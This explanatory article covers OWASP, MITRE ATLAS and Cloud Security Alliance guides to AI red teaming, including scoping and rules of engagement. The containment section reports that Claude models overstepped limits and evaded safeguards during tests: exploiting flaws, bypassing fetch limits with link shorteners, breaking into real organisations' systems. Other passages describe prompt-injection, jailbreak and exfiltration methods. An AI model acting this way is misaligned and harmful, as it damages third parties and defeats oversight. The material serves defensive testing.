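# OWASP, MITRE and Cloud Security Alliance guides to AI red teaming

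## What the guides are and who writes them

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system as an adversary would, to find its failures before an adversary does. Three nonprofits publish much of the guidance that companies follow when they red-team their own chatbots and agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes free guidance on building secure software. MITRE runs research centres for the US government and maintains public catalogues of the methods attackers use. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) promotes good practice in securing cloud services and, more recently, AI. Between 2021 and 2026, the three organisations published five documents that together cover a test from the first planning meeting to the hiring of an outside firm.

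### Red teaming before and after language models

Security departments had red teams long before they had language models to test. In *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, the proposal behind OWASP's work on AI red teaming, Sankar and Dunn (2024) compare red teaming with penetration testing, which is more common. A penetration tester works methodically to find as many weaknesses as possible inside an agreed boundary, often with the help of the client's IT staff. A red team pursues a set objective by stealth, using any route a real intruder might choose, including lying to employees or walking into the building. The exercise also tests whether the client's staff notice and react. For an online retailer, a penetration test might produce a list of forty flaws in the web shop, while a red-team exercise might end with the team obtaining customers' card numbers or being caught by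 a security guard.

A red team's findings depend heavily on its brief and its tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a red team testing a bank's security. Lockpicks help if the team is testing the doors, but they reveal its purpose if it is trying to talk its way past the staff.

People use the term more loosely when they apply it to AI. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) defines it to include the safety of users, the security of the operator, the trust of users and partners, and performance. OWASP wants testers to act as affected users as well as attackers. Much of this work needs no stealth, and some of it involves no intruder. A buyer who expects red teaming in the older sense may receive something closer to a penetration test with a content review attached. To avoid such misunderstandings, OWASP urges everyone involved to agree on scope and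 objectives before they begin.

Testing a language model also differs from testing ordinary software because the same input can produce different output each time. An attack on a model might work only once in twenty tries, whereas a conventional flaw, such as a login page that accepts an empty password, works every time. If the tries are independent, a tester who makes ten has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of seeing no success and may report the system safe, while an attacker with a script can keep trying. OWASP therefore asks testers to judge results by statistical thresholds instead of single breaches. It also asks how anyone can tell an attacker's influence from ordinary error if a model is right only a little over 90% of the time to begin with.

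A deeper difference is how a model takes in text. A well-built database query keeps the command separate from the customer's input, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the database treats it as a name and doesn't run it. According to Respan, a software vendor, language models have no equivalent defence, because the developer's instructions, the user's message, retrieved documents and the results of tools all reach the model as one stream of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), with no enforced boundary between them. The model has to work out from context which parts to obey. In a September 2026 announcement from OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded its list of top risks for language-model applications, drew the practical conclusion that one should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and put enforceable limits on what it can reach and do.

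AI red teams also look for harmful content. Conventional testers do not report a rude error message as a security finding, but a retailer's chatbot can do real harm without a break-in if it insults a shopper, recommends a dangerous mix of cleaning products or invents a refund policy. OWASP's 2025 guide therefore extends the idea of an adversary to include the model itself and its output. OWASP's web page *AI Red Teaming* defines the practice more narrowly, as testing whether an attacker can get a system to act against its own constraints, whereas conventional red teams test whether an attacker can gain access to it. The guide's definition covers a refund policy that the model makes up with no attacker present, but the web page's does not. Two companies can therefore both report that they have "red-teamed" a chatbot when they have tested for quite different things.

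### The vocabulary, on one example

Suppose the retailer runs a customer-service chat agent on its website. The agent answers shoppers' questions about products and returns, looks up their orders, and can issue refunds.

An *agent* is a system in which a model chooses and carries out steps through tools, often with a memory of what it did before. If a shopper writes that a kettle arrived broken, the model can decide to fetch the order, check the returns policy, issue the refund and send a confirmation, whereas a plain chatbot would only explain how to ask for a refund. Huang (2025), who led the writing of CSA's guide to testing agents, makes the same distinction using a research assistant. An ordinary application writes a summary of recent work on quantum computing when asked, while an agent asked to watch the field for a breakthrough searches databases, stores what it finds, checks again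 later and sends an alert.

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, the application fetches documents and gives them to the model to answer from. For example, a retailer's model was not trained on this month's returns policy, so the application finds the relevant passage in the retailer's files and adds it to the model's input along with the shopper's question.

A *guardrail* is any control that developers place around a model to block unwanted input or output. It might be a filter that stops every reply containing a card number, or a line in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that forbids refunds without an order number. The filter is ordinary code and does the same thing every time, while the instruction works only if the model follows it.

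*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, a shopper tells the agent to disregard its rules and approve a refund for an order that does not exist. In the indirect form, the text is in something the model reads. For example, an attacker hides instructions in a product review, and the agent follows them when another shopper, who sees nothing odd, asks whether the product is any good. MITRE's catalogue includes a real case from 2023 in which researchers or users found that a malicious website, read through a ChatGPT plugin, could take control of a chat session and steal the conversation history.

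A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. For example, a shopper asks the agent for a thriller scene in which the hero explains, step by step, how to build a bomb, and the agent writes it. The line between jailbreaks and prompt injections is blurry because one message can be both. Roughly, an injection replaces the retailer's instructions with the attacker's, while a jailbreak gets past the model's refusals. The retailer's engineers need to know which has happened, because a strict spending limit on the refund tool contains the damage from an injection that triggers fraudulent refunds but doesn't stop the agent from explaining how to build a bomb.

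### Volunteers, members and sponsors

Members of the OWASP Foundation elect its seven directors, according to OWASP's *Global Board* page. OWASP says it has two flagship AI projects: the GenAI Security Project, which writes the red-teaming documents, and the AI Exchange.

Under OWASP's *Project Governance*, anyone may contribute to the GenAI project, with no selection process. Someone who wants to lead a new initiative writes a proposal of a page or two, which should include a version that costs nothing, and the core team and board vote on it. Most other decisions are made by "lazy consensus", which means the project may treat a proposal as agreed if nobody objects for at least 72 hours. An initiative's lead may, but need not, convene a board of outside experts to check the work. So when OWASP's press releases describe the project's output as peer-reviewed, that may mean only that other contributors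 read it.

Early in the red-teaming work, in June 2024, Sankar and Dunn called the field "still a black art" and added a joking notice to recruit hackers. By September 2026, OWASP reported that its GenAI project had more than 30,000 members, based on a LinkedIn count. Hundreds of people contributed to that year's edition of the project's risk list.

Companies supply much of the OWASP project's money. OWASP (2024) announced a sponsorship programme for the project in November 2024, two months before the red-teaming guide came out. Sponsorship costs from $7,500 a year for a small start-up to $35,000 for a company with more than 1,000 employees, according to OWASP's *Sponsorship Commitment* form. The benefits include having the sponsor's logo in each document the project produces. OWASP says on its *Become A Sponsor* page that sponsorship has no effect on governance. Most of the companies, including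 HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks and Snyk, on OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* page sell security products.

These are small sums for such firms, and no published rule lets a sponsor buy a vote. Firms more likely gain influence through their employees' work, since the people who are paid to spend time on a guide to AI red teaming often work for companies that sell red teaming. OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities* page offers corporate partners the chance to shape industry standards by contributing to the foundation's projects.

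MITRE is a not-for-profit company that says it operates six federally funded research centres for US government agencies. According to MITRE (2025), the law bars such centres from making products or competing with industry. MITRE publishes ATLAS, which MITRE (2023) describes as a living knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from real attacks and from red teams' demonstrations. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional intrusions.

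Industry has contributed to ATLAS from the start. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* reports that Microsoft and MITRE released the first version in autumn 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with help from IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and others. Version 2.0 followed in spring 2021 under the present name, Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems (ATLAS).

Companies also pay for part of ATLAS's growth. According to MITRE's *2025 Impact Report*, participants fund the research programme at its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, propose ideas and choose which projects to join. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 of them for their part in a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The 16 include Microsoft, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and HCA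 Healthcare. Their involvement probably both helps and limits ATLAS, because banks, hospital groups and security firms see real attacks early, but the attacks they see are those on organisations like themselves.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes through working groups, in which outside contributors write and a few staff assist. Its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) credits Ken Huang as lead author, along with about fifty contributors and reviewers and three CSA staff. The guide began as an internal research project at the company DistributedApps.ai and grew out of a public list of threats to agents that Huang had started. A CSA working group and OWASP's AI Exchange then took it on jointly. CSA documents can credit people informally; for example, a working draft by Bell and Charles (2025) invites anyone who believes they contributed to add their name. The finished agent guide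 also profiles five corporate "Premier AI Safety Ambassadors", including Microsoft and Deloitte.

The three bodies are closer to one professional community than to three independent authorities, so their agreement counts for less than it might seem to. People from OWASP worked on CSA's guide. Fujitsu sponsors OWASP's project and belongs to MITRE's centre. Microsoft helped to found MITRE's ATLAS and is one of CSA's ambassadors.

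### Five documents of four kinds

OWASP calls its January 2025 guide a "high-level, introductory primer", the first in a series, and warns that its blueprint lists techniques without developing them into full methodologies. The hands-on sequel, *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), came 21 months later and is dated 20 October 2026 on OWASP's page. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, had announced version 1.0 as newly released on 1 July 2026, but the same notice called it a draft open for public comment. The July text was therefore a draft, and test plans based on it are worth checking against the October edition.

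Between the two, OWASP published the Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling for organisations choosing a testing firm or an automated tool. It was new when Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) covered it on 12 February.

| Date | Document | Publisher | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | ATLAS (under that name) | MITRE | Attack catalogue, with monthly releases since 2026 |
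| January 2025 | GenAI Red Teaming Guide | OWASP | Process guide, introductory |
| 28 May 2025 | Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide | Cloud Security Alliance, with OWASP's AI Exchange | Test list for agents |
| February 2026 | Vendor Evaluation Criteria, version 1.0 | OWASP | Buying guide |
| 20 October 2026 | GenAI Red Teaming Manual, version 1.0 | OWASP | Process guide, hands-on, in eight phases |

The kind of guide matters when judging a supplier's claims. A process guide sets out the order of work in an engagement, which is a single exercise with an agreed target, scope, rules and report. A catalogue records attacks that have happened or that researchers have shown to be possible. Nobody can comply with a catalogue, so when a supplier says it has "tested against ATLAS", a buyer learns where the attacks came from but not how many the supplier tried or how hard it tried. CSA's guide (Huang) is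 mainly a list of things to test. It covers twelve categories of weakness in agents and leaves threat modelling, risk ranking and repairs to other publications. The retailer could reasonably use four of the five guides at once, taking the order of work from the manual, attacks from ATLAS, tests of the refund tool from CSA and questions for bidders from the vendor criteria.

The OWASP and CSA guides also have different terms of use. OWASP lets anyone adapt its 2025 guide, even commercially, if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. CSA permits only personal, informational, noncommercial use of its guide and forbids modification, which is an obstacle for a consultancy that wants to turn the text into its own test plan.

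All five documents are voluntary, and a company that follows one gets findings about its own system but no product certification. OWASP offers the content of its site without a warranty of accuracy. A company may still have to red-team for other reasons. The 2025 guide gives the example of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, which requires start-ups to run red-team exercises that cover security, copyright and content abuse. A large customer can also require a supplier to follow one of the guides by writing it into a contract.

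## Setting the scope and the rules of an engagement

OWASP's October 2026 manual divides an engagement into eight phases. OWASP's 2025 guide covers much the same work in eleven activities, from scoping to a retest after repairs. The table below roughly matches the phases to the activities. The phase descriptions are based on NeuralTrust's account of the July draft. OWASP's summary of the October edition lists the same phases in the same order.

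| Phase in the manual | What the testers do | Nearest activities in the 2025 guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and scoping | Set objectives, put a team together, agree the rules of engagement | Scoping and targeting; finding or building data sets and attack tools; scheduling |
| 2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Learn how the target works and what defends it, for example by inferring the model family from the way it refuses requests | Execution of testing |
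| 3. Surface mapping | Chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system | Execution of testing |
| 4. Exploitation | Attack, using prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned documents and other methods | Execution of testing |
| 5. Persistence and escalation | Check whether a compromise outlasts one chat session or opens up restricted actions | Execution of testing |
| 6. Post-exploitation and impact | Work out what data leaked, how far the damage spreads and how serious it is | Execution of testing |
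| 7. Evaluation and reporting | Score the results so that others can reproduce them, and report them | Reporting; debrief; corrections to the report or the tests |
| 8. Post-engagement and remediation | Give the defenders a way to detect each successful attack, and keep the attacks as automatic tests | Passing risks to risk managers; review of methods; retest; report on the retest |

Attacking takes up five of the manual's eight phases but only one of the eleven activities on the older 2025 list. Seven of the list's activities come after the testing. The manual would therefore be the better plan for the testers' two weeks at the retailer, and the 2025 list for the month afterwards, when somebody has to make the repairs and check that they worked.

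### Choosing what to test

Few companies have the resources to red-team every AI application they run. In its 2025 guide, OWASP advises ranking them by risk, with simple text classifiers near the bottom and three kinds of application near the top: chatbots open to customers, applications that handle sensitive data, and applications that trigger business actions such as payments. Anyone can attack a public chatbot, sensitive data is worth stealing, and an application that can act may do damage before a human reads its output. OWASP also recommends an inventory of where the organisation uses language models. Without one, the ranking may miss the riskiest application, such as a tool that a sales team bought on its own.

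Exposure to the public is probably the least reliable of these criteria. OWASP suggests that internal applications might carry less risk than external ones, but the same guide describes attacks on Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that mostly exploited weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model. These attacks were disclosed at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. An assistant that only employees can open may still read an email from a stranger, or fetch the salary file for anyone who asks in plain English. A company that postpones tests of all its internal assistants until next year could leave its riskiest one untested.

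Planners also have to choose which stage of the system's life to test. When a company acquires a model, OWASP has testers check where it came from, scan it for malware and try to get past its safety training. During training, they look for ways to tamper with the data. Once the application is serving users, they attack the running software, including its database and its filters. Early tests leave more options for acting on the results, since a retailer that finds problems with a model before launch can pick another. But they reveal little about parts of the system that haven't been connected yet, such as a refund tool.

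The guide from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) treats red teaming before release and after release separately. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends running prompt-injection tests regularly, and at least before deployment. A sensible minimum for the retailer would be a full engagement shortly before launch and a shorter one after each change of model or tools.

The company must also decide whether to test the model alone or the whole application around it. Model-only tests are fast and cheap, and OWASP notes that the common automated tools mostly suit standalone models or web interfaces. These tests make sense for a company comparing models before it buys one. For a finished product, OWASP wants testers to evaluate the system with all its components, which its guide divides into four layers. The OWASP AI Exchange says testers should send their attacks through the application's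 own interface rather than directly to the model, so that the test also covers the filters that protect the model.

The scope should also include the languages to test in. In one engagement that OWASP describes, testers asked a Japanese car maker's chatbot in both Japanese and English about legal blood-alcohol limits. The chatbot answered the English question with the limits for English-speaking countries, an error that testing only in Japanese would have missed. A driver in Japan who relied on that answer could be arrested.

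### Access and objectives

What testers find depends a good deal on what they know at the start. In a black-box test, they have only what the public has. In a grey-box test, the client gives them inside information, such as the system prompt, a list of the agent's tools and access to its logs. In an assumed-breach test, they take the role of an attacker who has already got in, perhaps with an employee's stolen password, and examine how much further they could go.

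Black-box testing most closely resembles an outsider's attack, so its findings are hard for a sceptical manager to dismiss. But it is slow. Testers with two weeks may spend half that time working out which tools the agent has, while a real attacker can take a year. OWASP thinks a grey-box or assumed-breach test may yield more for systems deeply integrated into business processes. Some checks also require inside access. For example, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends bypassing the model and sending made-up tool requests straight to the software that controls access to the tools, to see whether that software refuses them on its own. A grey-box finding may depend on a fact no outsider could learn, so the report should record what the testers knew when each attack worked.

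OWASP suggests investigating the model's internal structure, including the number of layers and the dimensions of its networks. This may help a company that trains its own models, but a retailer that rents one from a supplier usually doesn't know these figures and couldn't change them. Its testers would do better to spend the time checking the refund tool's permissions.

OWASP also asks the client to define the outcomes it fears before work begins, such as the theft of critical data or unintended behaviour in an important business workflow. The retailer could ask its testers to obtain a refund that the returns policy forbids. They could then use jailbreaks, forged emails, a flaw in the refund software or a mix of the three, and the finance director would understand the result. If the retailer asked them only to try 500 jailbreak prompts, they could finish the job without learning whether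 the company could lose money.

The OWASP guide is less helpful on how to judge an engagement. It suggests metrics such as the number of weaknesses found and exploited, but says the real measure is whether the engagement effectively tested the agreed use cases and attack scenarios. The second standard is much better, because a team that gets credit for each flaw has a reason to report many trivial ones. The OWASP AI Exchange makes this standard stricter by having the client and testers agree on minimum coverage in advance, meaning which parts of the system the team will test, how deeply, and with how many inputs. The team then reports anything left untested as a finding.

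### Exclusions and permission

OWASP asks for a scope that states precisely which models and systems to test, which types of test to run, and which areas or activities are off limits. CSET derives these limits from the threat model, a structured account of who might attack a system, how, and for what purpose. In its view, the threat model also determines what counts as harm. For example, a detailed discussion of knives is appropriate for a kitchen shop's chatbot but may be a problem on a children's homework site.

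OWASP wants legal, risk and information-security staff, along with any team that manages model risks, to agree on the metrics, the thresholds and the route for urgent findings. It also advises planners to ask the system's owners what they most fear losing, and to consult ordinary users, subject experts and representatives of affected groups where the risk concerns them. For the retailer, this means inviting someone from customer service, who will know which appeals for sympathy already persuade human staff to give refunds.

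A test that touches other firms' systems needs those firms' permission as well as the company's own. The retailer's agent probably runs on a rented model, sends refunds through a payment company and receives mail through a hosting provider. The retailer can ask these firms for consent, or replace their services with harmless stand-ins during the test.

OWASP also refers planners to the usual standards for security tests, which include "deconfliction", a way for the defenders to tell the test from a real attack. If the security staff see a burst of strange refund requests, for example, they need a number to call to check whether it is the test. Otherwise they may shut down the shop because of a test or, worse, ignore a real attack because they assume it is the test.

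### The rules of engagement

The rules of engagement set out in writing what testers may do, where, with which data, and when they must stop. OWASP sorts them into operational guidelines, safety controls and ethical boundaries. It gives only headings under each, so the client has to write the rules.

The operational guidelines cover the test environment, approved tools and techniques, record-keeping, communication, escalation and emergencies. For the retailer, one rule might require the testers to save every prompt and reply with the time and the model version. A supplier's update can change a language model's behaviour, so a log without the version number may be useless a month later. Another rule might require the testers to phone a named manager within fifteen minutes if they find a way to reach real customers' data.

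OWASP's list of safety controls covers data handling, access to the model, monitoring of its output, incident response, the ability to roll back changes, and the necessary permissions. Rolling back is harder with an agent that has a memory. Closing the chat window doesn't erase what the agent stored, so an instruction planted during one test can spoil the results of a later one. The retailer should copy the agent's memory and document store before testing starts and restore them between tests, unless the test is about what persists.

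The ethical boundaries cover protected groups and sensitive topics, restricted content, privacy and regulation. They matter because AI red teamers produce unpleasant material as part of the job. For example, they have to write messages in a particular dialect to test whether an agent treats customers who use it worse, and provoke the agent to test whether it will insult people. The rules should specify who does this work, who sees the output, how long the company keeps it, and what nobody may try to generate.

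### A one-page scope for the retailer

The retailer from the earlier examples is about to launch its agent, which answers questions from a store of policy documents and product sheets, reads customers' emails, remembers past contacts and can refund up to $200 without asking a human. The retailer has hired a red team for ten working days. The scope might read as follows.

| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
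| Target | A staging copy of the agent (a private duplicate for testing) with the same model version, instructions, filters, tool permissions and $200 limit as the version about to go live |
| Assets | Refund money; customers' names, addresses and orders; the document store; the agent's memory |
| Attackers | A shopper with an ordinary account; a stranger who can only send email; a supplier who uploads product sheets. Also an honest shopper whom the agent might mislead |
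| Access | Two days black-box; six days grey-box, with the system prompt, tool list and logs; two days assumed-breach, starting with a hostile product sheet already in the store |
| Objective 1 | A refund goes out that the returns policy forbids, or refunds on one order add up to more than $200 |
| Objective 2 | One customer's personal details reach another person, in the chat or by email |
| Objective 3 | An honest shopper hears a returns policy that differs from the written one, because of the agent's own error, an altered document or a false memory |
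| Minimum coverage | Every attacker against every objective within that attacker's reach, in English and Spanish |
| Exclusions | The live shop and real customers' data; the systems of the model supplier, payment company and mail host; flooding the service with traffic; deceiving staff; content that is illegal to create even in a test |
| Stop conditions | A message or payment reaches a real person; real customer data appears; the agent or a testing tool contacts any address outside the approved list; the security desk calls a halt |
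| Test accounts | Twelve invented customers with invented orders, some above $200, and mailboxes that exist only inside the staging network. Each record contains a unique made-up phrase, so that testers can recognise leaked data |

Most of these terms follow from what the agent can read and do. The stranger is on the list because anyone can email the agent without an account or password, and the email can contain an indirect prompt injection. In a nearly identical sample threat model from CSET, an assistant with access to email and private company data follows hidden instructions and sends the data to an attacker. The supplier can do something similar through the document store. The honest shopper is not an attacker, but if the agent promises a year to return a $900 sofa, the retailer will have to deal with a customer who bought it because of that promise.

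The first objective includes the total per order because a $200 limit on each refund may not limit the total loss. An agent that pays $150 twice for the same broken kettle stays within its limit both times. The testers should also check whether the limit is in the refund tool's code or only in the system prompt.

The exclusions also leave a gap, because a real thief will ignore them. This team won't find out whether a caller could persuade service staff to override the agent. If the retailer follows the OWASP AI Exchange's rule on untested areas, the report will include that gap, and the directors can decide whether to pay for another test. The retailer leaves the choice of individual attacks until later, when its testers can draw on MITRE's ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10 risk lists.

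The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to confirm that the system's controls work under normal conditions before they begin the attacks. If nobody has checked that the agent refuses an ordinary late return, a tester who gets a refund for one can't tell whether the attack bypassed the control or the control never worked.

### How scopes fail

If the retailer had asked for a test of the model alone, the testers would have sent it many hostile prompts, counted the refusals and perhaps reported that it behaves well. They would not have learned whether the refund tool checks that an order belongs to the person asking, because the model on its own has no refund tool. OWASP warns that a model may pass most automated tests without being secure, or fail them without being insecure, since the tests may not suit it.

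Testing a model without its application can lead testers to miss a flaw or overstate the same one. OWASP's guide uses the example of images in Markdown, a simple way of formatting text. An attacker gets the model to include an image whose web address contains a customer's details. When the chat window tries to load the image, it sends the details to the attacker's server. In a model-only test, this looks like a harmless line of text, and a tester could easily overlook it. A more alert tester might report it as a serious leak when the real application strips out unfamiliar web addresses. Only a test of the whole application can show whether the details would leak.

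Vague objectives cause damage that is harder to notice. If the scope asks the team to "make sure the assistant is safe and secure", one tester may spend the fortnight provoking insults while another looks for stolen addresses, and both are following the scope. People with a stake in the answer then argue about what matters after the report has arrived. Vague objectives also make it easy to choose the wrong tool. CSET points out that software that tricks an assistant into emailing secrets to an attacker can't fully represent the risk of the same assistant wrecking a company's systems with no attacker involved.

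Testing on the live system is the mistake most likely to hurt someone outside the company. The agent could pay out real money, email real customers or store a tester's false instruction and act on it for a shopper a week later. A reasonable argument for doing it anyway is that staging copies drift from production. They may have an older model, looser permissions or a filter switched off for debugging. OWASP recommends test environments that closely mimic real deployment, and the OWASP AI Exchange asks for the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production.

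The retailer can satisfy both by copying the live system's configuration without its outside connections. The refund tool keeps its real permissions but pays into a dummy ledger, and the mail tool delivers only to the invented customers. The copy can't answer a few questions, such as whether the night shift notices an attack on the live shop. For those, a short exercise with test accounts and a supervisor on the phone is safer than opening the whole live system to the testers.

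### Keeping the test contained

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions by its Claude models that revealed problems with containment. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies.

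Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that one of the agents assigned to find things online sent the Philadelphia police false information about a murder. In response, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

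The link shorteners are the most useful detail for writing rules of engagement, because a control that inspects the address an agent requests can miss a short link that redirects elsewhere. The retailer should therefore block outgoing traffic at the staging network, so that the block applies to every address, and treat any attempt to get out as a reason to stop.

More serious cases had come to light over the summer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs of hacking exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic's prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the test environment. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

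In one exercise, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. Claude couldn't reach the simulated company, found the real site instead, took credentials from it and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The retailer should therefore check that none of its invented customers and suppliers share a name or email domain with a real one.

The incidents also show how long a breach of scope can go unnoticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't detected anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the company had missed in its first search and found only in August. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations, and watching the logs in real time, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.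 The first measure takes little effort. Before the test, someone tries to open a public website from the staging machine and confirms that the attempt fails.

Anthropic's prompt had set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data, and Anthropic thought that stating plainly which systems were in and out of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It is therefore worth stating the scope in the prompt of any AI agent that takes part in a test, but it would be unwise to rely on this, because in October's cases Claude got around restrictions that already existed.

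Some testers leave internet access on deliberately, so fixing the configuration doesn't prevent every problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, left it on when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in such tests.

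The retailer has little reason to expect its customer-service agent to attack third parties, since the agent is far less dangerous than a model told to break into a network with its cyber safeguards off. The testers' own tools may pose a greater risk. OWASP recommends using language models to simulate sophisticated attacks, and a model used this way has much the same task as Claude had in those hacking exercises. The stop conditions in the retailer's scope therefore apply to the testing tools as well as the agent.

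For the stop, the retailer could copy a measure from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic built an automatic monitor that checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The retailer doesn't need a specially trained monitor, because an ordinary firewall rule that cuts the connection, kills the run and phones the manager on duty would provide most of the same protection.

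Containment can make a test less realistic, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. If an agent's job is to browse the web, cutting the connection removes much of what the testers want to examine. The retailer loses little realism, because its agent handles only documents, emails, orders and refunds, all of which the retailer can duplicate inside a closed network.

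## Choosing which attacks to test: MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP risk lists

The retailer's scope names three outcomes for the testers to aim at but leaves the choice of attacks to them. They can't test everything in ten days, so they have to choose. Two public resources can help them do this. ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of the steps attackers take, and OWASP's Top 10 lists cover the most serious risks. The third risk on OWASP's current list for language-model applications is "excessive agency", which roughly means that an agent has more power than its job requires. That is a good reason to worry about the refund tool, but it isn't a specific attack that a tester can carry out. ATLAS has entries for such attacks, including planting a false memory in an agent.

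### How ATLAS is built

MITRE arranged ATLAS in the same grid format as its older catalogue, ATT&CK. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. The techniques in a column are methods of achieving that aim, and some have sub-techniques. MITRE links techniques to defensive measures, called mitigations, and to case studies, which each describe an attack as a sequence of techniques.

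MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July release, has 16 tactics. Fourteen link to a matching tactic in ATT&CK and follow the usual course of a break-in, from reconnaissance to impact. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers ways to reach a model, from using a product built on it to knowing its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on or crafting inputs to fool it.

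The retailer can assume that attackers have model access, since anyone can open the chat window. Staging deserves more thought, because an attacker can rent the same model as the retailer, write a plausible system prompt for it and try hundreds of emails in private until one works. The retailer's logs would show only the last email. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it hard to prevent.

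Testers still need ATT&CK for the ordinary computers around the model. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, by the training firm CyberDefenders, describes the typical attack as beginning with conventional steps, such as phishing for a password, and turning to AI techniques only once the intruder reaches the model. ATT&CK is also far bigger than ATLAS. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October edition has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone, and the whole edition covers 182 known groups of attackers.

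### One technique and one case study

The first technique in the ATLAS file is Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000). An attacker reads a company's public technical material to learn how it uses AI and then tailors the attack. The entry has three sub-techniques, which cover journals and conference papers, preprints, and technical blogs. It also has a link to the equivalent ATT&CK technique, a tag for the kind of system it concerns, and a label for the strength of the evidence.

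For the retailer, the blog sub-technique matters most. Suppose one of its engineers publishes a launch post that names the model, describes the refund tool and mentions that the agent reads email. An outsider can learn in five minutes what the testers might spend their two black-box days working out. To test this technique, a tester spends an hour reading what the retailer's staff have published.

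A case study also shows the order of the steps in an attack. CyberDefenders describes one from 2020, in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that decided whether to grant requests for cloud resources. Without touching the model's code, the team sent it enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

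Copying the model did no damage by itself, but it let the team rehearse attacks on the copy without anyone noticing. A tester who treats copying a model and fooling it as separate items on a list would miss this connection, and might report the copying as a minor leak of intellectual property.

Microsoft's attack was an exercise, but ATLAS also includes real incidents. Kumar's *MITRE ATLAS Framework 2026* explains that MITRE labels each case study as one or the other. Kumar's example of a real incident is SesameOp, in which attackers used a legitimate AI assistant service as a hidden channel for controlling compromised machines. Kumar also warns that practitioners trust ATLAS case studies as much as ATT&CK's records of attackers' methods, though the evidence for the case studies is much weaker. A buyer who hears that ATLAS contains dozens of "real-world" cases should ask how many involved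 a real attacker.

### What the maturity labels measure

In September 2025, MITRE began to label each technique by the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

| Label | Evidence | How it would look for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | A university team fools a model in its lab |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system | Hired testers fool a copy of the retailer's agent |
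| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident | A thief fools the live agent and takes the money |

Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users of the ATLAS website sort the grid by these labels. The retailer could reasonably start with the realized techniques that someone could use against its agent, then test the demonstrated ones. It could leave the feasible ones until last unless the damage would be severe or the test would take little effort.

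The labels reflect the strength of the published evidence for an attack, but they are easy to misread as ratings of difficulty. MITRE labels the search of technical blogs only "feasible", although reading a blog takes no skill and attackers surely do it, because nobody writes incident reports about it. A low label is therefore weak grounds for skipping a test that takes an hour. The labels also don't measure how much harm an attack would do.

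A technique and its sub-techniques can have different labels. For example, Acquire Public AI Artifacts (collecting the models, data and software that a company has left in public view) has the top label, "realized", but its sub-technique for data sets is only "demonstrated". Testers should look up the label for the exact method they plan to use.

### How ATLAS turned to agents

ATLAS began with attacks on models that classify things, such as malware detectors, and has grown quickly as companies have given tools to language models. The table combines MITRE's counts for June 2021 and September 2025 with May 2026 counts from MITRE (2026), CyberDefenders and EC-Council, a certification body.

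| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021, at launch | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not stated | 13 |
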